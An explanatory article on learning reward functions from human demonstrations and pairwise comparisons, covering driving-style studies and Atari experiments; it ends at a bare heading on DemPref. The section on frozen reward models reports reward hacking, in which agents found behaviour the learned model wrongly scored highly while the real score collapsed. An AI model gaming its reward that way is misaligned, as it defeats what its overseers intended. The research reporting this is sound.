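# Learning a reward from demonstrations and pairwise comparisons together

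## What demonstrations and comparisons tell a learner

In reward learning, a part of machine learning and robotics, a system infers what people want from what they do or choose. It learns a reward function, which gives every way of behaving a score, higher for better, and then searches for behaviour that scores well. Two common kinds of evidence are demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, and comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two attempts. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists learning from each as a separate paradigm. A smaller line of work combines the two, often by using demonstrations to narrow down the reward and then asking comparison questions about what remains uncertain.

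The alternative is to write the reward by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) doubted that anyone could easily write down how the different aims of driving should trade off. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published driving rewards. For the nine where they could work out the scores, they compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine give the crash the higher score. Even the strictest would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans. All eight research teams that explained how they arrived at their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked acceptable.

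### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one lane change. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry and only two features matter, progress along the road and clearance from other cars, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Writing ξ for a trajectory and Φ(ξ) for its list of features, the usual reward in this literature is a weighted sum:

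R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁ × progress + w₂ × clearance

The learner only has to find the reward weights w, which set how much each feature counts. This makes the problem small enough to solve with little data, but if passengers also care about sudden braking and nobody included braking as a feature, the learner can't discover that from any amount of data. Only the proportions between the weights affect which trajectory is best, so Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cap the length of w at 1.

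The table gives made-up numbers for three manoeuvres, and the reward that each would earn from three drivers with different weights.

| Manoeuvre | Progress | Clearance | Hasty driver (0.9, 0.3) | Even driver (0.7, 0.7) | Cautious driver (0.3, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in at once | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Wait for a gap | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stay behind the lorry | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

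### From a person's choice to a belief about the weights

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and find that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward with every weight set to zero fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In the lorry example, a flawless driver who waits for a gap could be the even driver, or any other driver who gives clearance between two-thirds and twice the weight of progress.

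Real drivers are not flawless, so most methods replace "the person picks the best trajectory" with "the person probably picks a good one". Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward. With a coefficient β added, this is the Boltzmann model:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′))

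The denominator sums over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have produced. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person follows their own reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1.

The sum, or normalising term, accounts for the manoeuvres the person passed up. If every possible manoeuvre had the same high clearance, a demonstration with high clearance should not change the learner's estimate of how much clearance matters. Without the sum, the learner will infer that clearance matters a great deal. The sum also takes a lot of computing time. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network with over 300,000 segments, and reduced the computation by summing over a smaller class of reasonably good routes.

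For a comparison the sum has two terms. The Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, gives the probability that a person with weights w prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂:

P(ξ₁ preferred | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ₁)) / [exp(β w·Φ(ξ₁)) + exp(β w·Φ(ξ₂))]

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats the two formulas as one formula for choosing from a set. In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories that the learner shows them, and in a demonstration they choose from all the trajectories they might have demonstrated. Nobody observes this second set, so the learner can be wrong about what it contains. For example, if a driver waits because they failed to notice an early gap, the formula wrongly treats them as having chosen not to cut in.

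Bayes' rule then turns choices into a belief, a probability distribution over weights:

new belief in w ∝ P(the person's choice | w) × old belief in w

Suppose the learner starts by giving each of the three drivers a probability of one third and assumes β = 5. It sees one demonstration, in which the person waits for a gap. The probabilities move to 23% hasty, 43% even and 34% cautious, which doesn't clearly favour any of them. The learner then asks whether the person would rather cut in at once or stay behind the lorry, and the person chooses to cut in. The cautious driver falls to 6%, and the other two share the rest almost equally. If the choices are independent given the weights, the two updates give the same result in either order. Order still matters in practice because a learner that has seen a demonstration can use it to choose its question.

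### Rich but distorted, accurate but thin

A demonstration constrains several reward weights at once. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a path may cross a rug, dirty the rug and reach a goal. If a person compares two paths to the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the learner learns that crossing the rug is bad but learns nothing about the goal. If the person instead demonstrates a path to the goal that avoids the rug, the learner can also rule out rewards under which the goal is bad or a dirty rug is good, because the person could have gone elsewhere or dirtied the rug.

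Bıyık and colleagues point out that the answer to a pairwise comparison can carry at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, because it has only two possible values. Identifying one reward among a thousand equally likely ones therefore takes at least ten answers, even if every question is ideal and every answer is correct. A demonstration is a choice among far more than two options, so it can carry more than one bit.

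How much this matters depends on the amount of data. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how large a region of reward weights remains possible in a grid world after feedback of a single kind. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left a smaller region than demonstrations. The lorry example shows why. However often a flawless driver demonstrates waiting for a gap, the learner never finds out which of the two inferior manoeuvres that driver would prefer, but it can learn this from a comparison. If the driver prefers cutting in, clearance cannot count for more than progress, so the possible ratio of clearance's weight to progress's weight shrinks from between two-thirds and two to between two-thirds and one.

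That result assumes a teacher who makes no mistakes. Without this assumption, demonstrations can be less informative than comparisons even when data are scarce. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulation that demonstrations carry the most information when people are highly rational, but comparisons carry more when people act very noisily. Someone choosing almost at random from a large set will often demonstrate a trajectory that reveals little, whereas the learner can choose an informative pair to ask about. The lorry example shows the same pattern. At β = 5, a demonstration yields 0.28 bits on average and the best comparison yields 0.39. At β = 20, the demonstration yields 1.05 bits and the best comparison 0.76.

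Demonstrations are likely to be noisy, especially in robotics. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, observe that the controls people use to steer a robot arm are imprecise and often move fewer joints than the arm has. Comparing two finished movements doesn't require skill with the controls. Ghosal and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback with seven people in a grid world, where the researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. The participants answered comparisons almost perfectly. For demonstrations, the learner did better when it estimated β from each person's other data than when it assumed β = 1. The small sample and deliberately difficult controls make this weak evidence of how much the two kinds of feedback differ in reliability elsewhere, but the paper also gives a mathematical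 reason to avoid setting β too high. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the model gives to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so when β is uncertain, it is safer to underestimate people's reliability than to overestimate it.

A lower β models demonstrations as more widely scattered around what the person wants, so it does not correct for a habit, which shifts them consistently in one direction. Drivers prefer an autonomous car to be more timid than they are themselves, according to earlier work that Bıyık and colleagues cite. A hundred demonstrations from such a driver will agree with one another, so the learner's estimate will steadily converge on the wrong weights. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person judges how the car behaves instead of driving it. But when two trajectories are nearly identical, the person's answer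 is close to random.

### Three uses of a demonstration

"Combining demonstrations and comparisons" can mean quite different things, depending on what the learner does with the demonstration.

Demonstrations can serve as a prior over rewards. The learner applies the Boltzmann model to them and uses the resulting belief as the starting point for its questions, as in the lorry example. DemPref, the method used by Palan and colleagues and by Bıyık and colleagues, works this way. A mistake in a demonstration directly affects the learner's belief, and later answers have to outweigh it.

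Demonstrations can also supply a starting policy, a first rule for what to do in each situation. Imitation learning trains this policy to copy the demonstrations without inferring a reward. People then compare the behaviour the policy produces, and the learner fits a reward to their answers and improves the policy against that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) mentions two well-known projects that use both demonstrations and comparisons, one on Atari games and the other on InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model. Both projects train a first policy by imitation. When demonstrations are used only in this way, a bad one does not count as evidence about the reward. It still affects which behaviour people see, and their comparisons cannot correct a fault they are never shown.

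The last possibility is to treat the demonstration as the winner of comparisons. If the person were perfectly rational, their demonstration would be at least as good as every alternative, so the learner can pair it with trajectories of its own and record a win for the demonstration each time, without asking the person. This suits neural network rewards because it avoids summing over all possible trajectories, which is usually infeasible for them. However, once the learner performs the task better than the person did, some of the recorded wins are false. In addition to the prior, Palan and colleagues use a version in which the demonstration can lose. The person sees it beside two new trajectories and ranks all three, and if a new one comes first, it replaces the demonstration in the next question.

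## Driving: how each source falls short on its own

Most early work on personal driving styles used demonstrations alone, which makes sense only if people want the car to drive as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* by letting people ride in a car that copied their driving.

### Drivers who dislike their own driving

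Fifteen students, most of them aged 18 to 24, used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a 9.6-mile track in OpenDS, a driving simulator shown on a projection screen. The track had 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning left at a light. Later they returned as passengers for six of those tasks, which the researchers grouped into four. Each came in four styles: a defensive car, an aggressive car, another participant's driving and, without their knowing it, their own. In a pilot, people had recognised their own driving because the simulator's brake and steering were too sensitive, so the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed out the unsteady driving.

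The passengers rated each ride, including how much they would want that style for everyday use. To compare the style passengers liked with their own driving style, Basu and colleagues gave every drive a defensiveness score. The score was the average of features such as the distance to the car in front, the braking distance before a junction and the top speed in a turn, all put on a common scale where higher values meant more caution.

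Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred styles scored as more defensive than the participants' own (p = 0.012). That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats about sixty ratings from fifteen people as if each came from a different person. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another came up fast in the next lane, and stopping at a light and turning left. On a simpler lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. Several of them had left more space than even the defensive car, but still preferred the defensive car. One participant complained that the car in a recording of their own driving "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

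So it would not be enough to take someone's demonstrations and make the car a little more careful everywhere. The participants also had only four styles to choose from, which means the study can show that people reject their own style but not which style they want. *Drive My Way* (2026) makes the reward depend on the situation by adjusting the balance between safety, efficiency and comfort according to the traffic and the passenger's instructions. Experts review the resulting settings.

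People were also bad at recognising their own driving. On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. Anyone collecting demonstrations therefore cannot detect the problem by asking people whether they want the car to drive like them, because many will sincerely say yes.

A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), looked at the car's sideways movement and found much the same. Only some participants preferred their own style, and most favoured a passive one that adapted to traffic. Many misjudged how they drove and gave their own style mediocre ratings. According to the paper, people may come to accept more aggressive cars as they learn to trust them, so the gap may change.

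Some recent work still aims at imitation. The benchmark *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) trains a reward model on each person's trajectories and measures how closely the learned style matches the recorded one. A model can score well on this measure and still drive in a way the person would dislike as a passenger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes related work for generally measuring how well a car mimics the driver without asking the driver about the result. It proposes updating the car's speed on each stretch of road whenever the driver intervenes. These interventions are evidence of how people want the car to behave while it is in control.

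### Why more demonstrations do not help

The reason is visible in the formula that Bıyık and colleagues use to turn L demonstrations into a prior. It leaves out the normalising term:

belief in w ∝ exp(β w·[Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_L)]) × initial belief in w

If a person drives much the same way each time, every demonstration has roughly the same features, Φ̄, and the bracket is about L × Φ̄. The number of demonstrations then appears only multiplied by β, so twenty demonstrations at β = 1 count as much as one at β = 20. With a uniform initial belief, the most probable weights point in the direction of Φ̄ whatever L is, and extra demonstrations only concentrate the belief around that direction. Restoring the normalising term moves the peak, but its position still doesn't depend on L.

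Random slips average out of Φ̄, but a habit of following too closely stays in it. Recording the person on a wider range of roads doesn't help much, because if they follow too closely on every road, the new demonstrations will contain the same habit. Variety does help to separate features that always occur together on a single road, and Palan and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning works best with demonstrations from varied environments.

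### Seventy questions for one manoeuvre

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons without demonstrations. The learner constructs each question by setting up a traffic situation with another moving car, computing two trajectories that the controlled car could physically follow, and asking which one the person prefers. It picks the pair by volume removal, a rule that favours questions expected to eliminate a large share of the probability over the reward weights. In a driving simulation, this method learned the reward faster than asking questions without regard to earlier answers or choosing from ready-made questions.

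Two later studies reused the driving problem. The simulator shows a two-dimensional road on which another car moves from the right-hand lane into the middle one, and the person chooses between two trajectories for their own car. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes four features: distance to the nearest lane centre, speed, heading, and distance to the other car. The features are usually nonlinear functions of these measurements. For collisions, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues) uses −exp[−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)], where Δx and Δy are the sideways and lengthwise gaps between the cars. The value is −1 when the two cars coincide and rises towards 0 as they separate. The sideways gap has the larger weight because cars are longer than they are wide.

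Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people 150 questions each. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), a later version of the work, gives their ages as 18 to 53. With the speed fixed and only the steering left to optimise, about 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, which is a lot for one stretch of road. The learned weights were similar from person to person, with two exceptions, and Bıyık and Sadigh call this similarity consistent with the results of Sadigh and colleagues. One of the two exceptions preferred a collision to leaving the road. The other mistook some collisions for near misses and accepted them to keep up speed, so comparisons can also mislead when people misread what is on the screen.

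The original method also took an average of 79 seconds to compute each question, so a person answering seventy questions would wait more than an hour and a half in total. Bıyık and Sadigh cut this to about five and a half seconds per question by generating ten at a time. But the learner then has to choose all ten before it receives any of their answers, and it picks the first ten at random.

Learning from comparisons alone takes so many questions because, as Palan and colleagues observe, such methods are usually slow to find the rough region where the right weights lie, though they are quick and accurate once they have found it. The learner starts with equal probability on every direction of the weights, including directions that reward crashing. Each of four features can count for or against a trajectory, so only one direction in sixteen has all four signs right. It would therefore take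 four ideal yes-or-no answers just to learn that the person wants to stay in lane, keep moving, face forwards and avoid other cars. Guaranteeing a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the estimated and true weights takes at least six ideal answers with four features, and at least ten with seven. More are needed in practice, because real questions rarely split the possibilities in half and people make mistakes in their answers.

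Researchers often supply the obvious part of the reward by hand. Katz and colleagues define every feature so that more of it is better and forbid negative weights, which rules out fifteen-sixteenths of the possible weights. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), which uses seven driving features, draws its 7,000 questions from 19 "plausible" reward functions, after excluding those with faults such as encouraging the car to crash. Even when the signs of the weights are fixed, a question that is informative in theory can offer two absurd options. Katz and colleagues show one in which the car either rams another vehicle repeatedly or leaves the road and drives backwards. The learner would have known from a single demonstration of ordinary driving that the person wants neither.

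Better questions will not remove every limit of comparisons. Katz and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each, then had a small neural network learn one additional feature from the answers. Adding this feature improved predictions on a separate set of questions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The earlier finding that everyone wants roughly the same driving may therefore be partly due to features too crude to show how people differ.

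How reliably people answer also depends on what they see. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* followed each comparison with a second question about which feature had mattered most. Ten people trained one car with 20 of these double questions and another with 20 plain comparisons, and in new situations they chose the first car's behaviour 74% of the time. In a pilot, the estimated β for the comparison answers was 1.6 with plain questions and 5.65 with double ones. One likely reason is that the double questions used pairs of trajectories that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge.

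### How strong a prior can answers overturn?

Whether comparisons can correct a driver's habit depends on how much weight the learner has already given to the demonstrations.

In the lorry example, suppose someone would like to ride in the cautious driver's car but habitually cuts in when driving. The learner starts with the hasty, even and cautious drivers equally likely and receives only demonstrations of cutting in. The person then answers repeatedly whether the car should cut in or stay behind the lorry, and always chooses to stay behind. The table gives how many answers it takes for the cautious driver to become the most probable of the three, with β = 5 for the answers throughout.

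| Demonstrations of cutting in | Answers needed if β = 5 for demonstrations | Answers needed if β = 1 for demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 3 |
| 10 | 27 | 5 |

If the learner trusts demonstrations as much as answers, the person has to give two or three more answers to undo each extra demonstration. Most of those answers are needed to rule out the even driver, who is indifferent between the two options and could plausibly have given any of them. With β = 1 for the demonstrations, five answers outweigh ten demonstrations. The worst case is a prior that gives the right weights zero probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero and no number of answers can raise it.

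This is a reason to set β low for demonstrations even when the person drives very consistently. A β estimated from how well the demonstrations agree with one another would be high for the drivers with the strongest habits. But a low β discounts the whole demonstration, including what it gets right. A person who cuts in too sharply has also correctly shown that they want to stay on the road, and the learner now needs to ask more questions to confirm it.

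Another option is to build the prior from other people's driving. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) starts from 22 laps of a 2.4-kilometre handling track by skilled drivers told to drive either comfortably or quickly. The recordings cover five styles. In a simulation experiment, a model built from four of them acts as an imaginary passenger, and the fifth is the main stand-in for the real one. Five values for each of the car's five driving parameters give more than 4.8 million possible pairs of settings. The researchers keep the 243 pairs on which the imaginary passenger has the strongest preference and give its answers to the learner before questioning the real passenger. These easy comparisons locate the rough region of the preferred settings, so the real passenger can concentrate on finer ones. How easily a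 passenger with unusual tastes can overturn the prior depends on how much weight the learner gives the imaginary passenger's answers.

*STAGE* (2026) instead uses imitation to teach the car to drive, and comparisons between pairs of recorded drives to teach it a continuous scale of driving style. The paper describes human annotation during training as too expensive. The scale lets the car vary its style without copying any one driver, but someone still has to find out which style a particular passenger wants, and the passenger's own driving may not reliably show this.

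## Atari games: demonstrations start the policy, comparisons train the reward

The driving studies could describe a trajectory with a handful of features, but a learner that plays a video game from the screen has only the pixels. Researchers therefore replace the weighted sum of features with a reward model, a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that comparisons alone can train such a network well enough for a computer to learn several Atari games without seeing the score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations, in the first large test of the combination with neural networks. Its algorithms are now outdated, but its results show in which games each source helped or did harm.

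In the basic version of the method, the demonstrations train only the policy, which selects an action for each screen. The reward model is trained only on comparisons.

### Why a random player needs a demonstration

Christiano and colleagues' learner began by pressing buttons at random, and its first 500 comparisons came from clips of this play. That is enough in Pong, where a random player sometimes hits the ball. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, nearly every pair shows two clips in which nothing good happens. The annotator should rate such clips equal, which only trains the reward model to give both the same reward. That reward doesn't encourage the learner to go anywhere new, so its next clips are just as uninformative.

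An earlier experiment shows that the obstacle here is exploration. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained agents on the real game score. Without demonstrations, their agent averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye, another game with rare points. With five recorded games from a human player, it averaged 4,638 and 42,457. Since both versions were trained on the real score, the agent without demonstrations did poorly because it rarely reached the places where points are earned, not because it lacked information about the reward.

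Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) identify the same problem in *PEBBLE* but avoid demonstrations, which they consider too hard to obtain. Before asking for any comparisons, they reward the agent for reaching situations far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips at least differ from one another. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) still uses such a phase. Lee and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking and robot manipulation, which leaves open whether variety alone would be enough in a game where points come only after a long sequence of correct moves.

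### The training protocol

Ibarz and colleagues reused the recordings that Hester and colleagues had made of an expert game tester. For the nine games in the study there are between three and nine recorded games each. At 15 steps a second, that comes to about 12 minutes of play for Breakout and 84 minutes for Q*bert. Training then runs as follows:

1. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.
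2. The policy plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds. The annotator picks the better clip, calls a tie, or rejects the pair as impossible to compare.
3. The reward model learns to predict these answers.
4. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the reward model.
5. The policy plays 100,000 steps and improves by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error, with the reward model supplying the reward.
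6. The annotator compares clips from the new play, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. Steps 5 and 6 repeat 500 times.

The imitation in step 1 needs no reward and therefore no normalising term. For each screen s, the policy network gives every action a value Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward after taking that action. If the expert took action a_E, the imitation loss is

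J_E = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where ℓ(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the network values moving left at 2.0 and moving right at 1.5, and the expert moved right. The loss is 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5, and it reaches zero only when moving right is worth at least 1 more than any alternative. This loss stays in force throughout training, and the learner never deletes the demonstrations from the memory it trains on.

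In step 3, the reward of a clip is the sum of the model's outputs over its 25 steps, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the sums for two clips into the probability P that the annotator prefers the first. A separate β is unnecessary because the network can scale its own outputs. Ibarz and colleagues also assume that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05. This limits the loss on any single answer to −ln 0.05, about 3. Otherwise, one mistaken answer on a pair where P is close to 0 or 1 could produce a very large loss and distort the reward.

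The annotator answers fewer questions per step as training goes on. The rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to about one-eleventh by the end of training, at 50 million steps. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises this kind of method because its several training stages make it complex.

### Automatic labels

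In one variant, the demonstrations also train the reward model. The program takes both agent clips from each of the k pairs in step 2, matches each clip with a random demonstration clip, and labels the demonstration as preferred. This automatically adds 2k labels to the annotator's k, so the first 500 annotator labels come with another 1,000.

Some of these labels must be false, since the expert may be waiting in one 1.7-second clip while the agent is scoring in the other. The labels are still reasonable on average, because Hester and colleagues found that pure imitation scored below the demonstrator in every game they tested. The program uses only clips from the first round, so it never labels the demonstrator as better than an agent that has since overtaken them. Later methods, such as the one in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), rank demonstrations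 and use both kinds of data throughout training.

### Nine games

Six of the games came from Christiano and colleagues' study. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are very hard to explore without demonstrations. They compared four setups: imitation only, comparisons only, both together, and both with automatic labels. They tested each setup that used comparisons with 6,800 labels, and also with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score, so the agent never saw it.

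The table gives average scores. Both columns with comparisons use all 6,800 labels. The imitation scores come from Hester and colleagues, who measured them slightly differently, so small differences between those scores and the others mean little.

| Game | Demonstrator | Imitation only | Comparisons only | Both, with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
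| Breakout | 38 | 4 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | no figure given | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which their method beats imitation. The count in the abstract is seven, the number in which they later say about 1,000 comparisons are enough. In the results section, they report that the method beats imitation in eight of the nine games, all but Private Eye, and that it does so in six games under every condition. The count of eight apparently includes results with more labels but excludes those with automatic labels, because with automatic labels and the full schedule the method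 also beats imitation in Private Eye.

Demonstrations mattered most where exploration was hard. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and in Hero extra labels did not help. In Q*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and 1,133 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single recorded game, improved performance significantly, and half did about as well as all of them. This fits the idea that demonstrations mainly solve the exploration problem, because one recording is enough to show the agent where to go.

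The Q*bert result is partly due to a weak baseline. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced Christiano and colleagues' reinforcement learning algorithm with one that can use demonstrations. In Q*bert, the new algorithm scored 5,800 without demonstrations and 14,000 with demonstrations and automatic labels, but the old one had already reached 13,000 with 5,500 labels. In Beamrider, the old algorithm scored 10,000 from comparisons alone, more than twice the new algorithm's best score in the table. The new algorithm did better in Enduro, where the old one scored nothing. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are better evidence that demonstrations help, since Hester and colleagues' agent barely scored in those games without them, even when trained on the true reward.

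Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, the full labelling schedule takes about nine hours, so halving it saves far more time than the demonstrations take. But they made this estimate by converting the program's labels into hours. They ran no experiment in which people labelled clips without demonstrations, so they could not measure the saving with real annotators. The estimate also depends on the choice of games, three of which they had picked because demonstrations were known to help, and it leaves out the time it takes to become an expert player.

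### Where one source damaged the other

In Enduro, a racing game, the demonstrations made the agent worse, though it still beat the expert's average of 641 points in every condition. Extra labels raised the score only when there were no demonstrations. The reward model cannot be the whole explanation, because Hester and colleagues found the same harm when they trained agents on the true score. Those agents scored 1,930 points with demonstrations and 2,200 without.

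The likely cause is the imitation loss. It penalizes the agent unless it values the expert's action at least 1 higher than any other, while the program rescales the learned rewards to a standard deviation of only 0.05 per step. The loss therefore penalizes the agent for preferring a better move on a screen from the demonstrations, however many comparisons support that move. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually switched the loss off during training, the agent did better on Enduro but worse on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

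Poor demonstrations do not always hurt the agent's performance. In Pong, the expert lost on average, but the agent reached 19 points with or without the demonstrations. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, was surprised that the method lets demonstrations override comparisons, since people are probably more reliable at comparing than at demonstrating. He suggested using the demonstrations as much as possible but following the comparisons where the two conflict. That would probably help in Enduro, but it assumes that the comparisons are more reliable.

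In Private Eye, imitation alone worked well, and adding comparisons made the agent much worse unless the program also added automatic labels. Ibarz and colleagues describe two general weaknesses of comparisons that probably explain this. Most pairs are ties when points are rare, and a comparison does not show how much better one clip is. A 10-point clip gets the same label against an 11-point clip as against a 100-point clip. Hester and colleagues note that some actions in Private Eye earn 10 points and others 25,000. So the agent began with a good policy and then trained on a reward that hardly distinguished small gains from large ones. Automatic labels probably helped because they also credit the long stretches in which the expert is on the right route but not yet scoring.

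The same labels did harm in Breakout. Good players knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it, but this expert never did. Training on the labels therefore led the reward model to give higher rewards to the expert's weaker style.

Imitation was also fragile for a reason unrelated to the expert's skill. The researchers accidentally blacked out the score in slightly different places in the demonstrations and in the agent's own play. This mismatch reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Adding noise to make the agent less sensitive to such differences hurt performance significantly.

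### Questions drawn at random

The method randomly selects the clips that people compare. Christiano and colleagues had tried to improve on random choice by training three reward models on different samples of the answers, generating ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showing people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it and dropped it because it slowed training.

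This contrasts with the driving simulations, where chosen questions beat random ones. Disagreement among three neural networks is a much rougher measure of uncertainty than a belief over a few reward weights, and the networks' predictions may differ most on clips that are just confusing. The Atari results therefore support starting from demonstrations, but they are not evidence about how much a well-chosen question helps afterwards.

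### Loopholes in a finished reward model

The method also requires the annotator to keep giving feedback until training ends. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from their most successful runs, froze them, and used each to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though they had a fully trained reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly, a problem called reward hacking. One cause is that the learned reward is often slightly mistimed, so an agent can repeat the actions that trigger it without completing the task.

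If the annotator keeps answering, they soon see clips of the exploit and can mark them as bad. Even then, scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained mistakes. Christiano and colleagues had seen a related failure in Pong when they collected all the labels at the start. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played endless volleys.

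In the experiments with people, annotators labelled a batch about every six hours, and each batch covered 12 of the 500 rounds. A full run at that pace takes more than ten days, so the nine hours of labelling are spread throughout it in short sessions.

### People instead of a program

The human annotators were contractors with no background in reinforcement learning, and only one run of each experiment with them was available. Their labels worked about as well as the program's in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

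Labelling mistakes explain part of the gap. People mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs, and when the researchers added errors to the program's labels at those rates, performance fell in Montezuma's Revenge but barely dropped in most games. The contractors' preferences also differed from the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball past and making an easy hit when play restarted. The contractors may only have been doing as they were told, since Christiano and colleagues' written instructions for Breakout begin with hitting the ball.

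People also tried to guide exploration through their answers, preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful. Ibarz and colleagues found that this trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour near the places people had rewarded. It can work in other games, such as Enduro, where Christiano and colleagues' annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Their agent did better than one trained on the game's real score with the same algorithm. But in the games hardest to explore, demonstrations gave more consistent guidance than people's answers did.

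A program supplied most of the labels, and a reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) suspected that it simply passed the game's own reward to the agent. The learned reward was not a perfect copy, because training on the true score gave better results in seven of the nine games when both methods used demonstrations. The same reviewer asked whether annotators should spend their time on more demonstrations instead of labels. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this directly. Half of the recordings worked about as well as all of them, so more games from the same player would probably have added little, but games from a player who knew how to tunnel in Breakout might have helped.

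## DemPref: a demonstration becomes a prior over rewards

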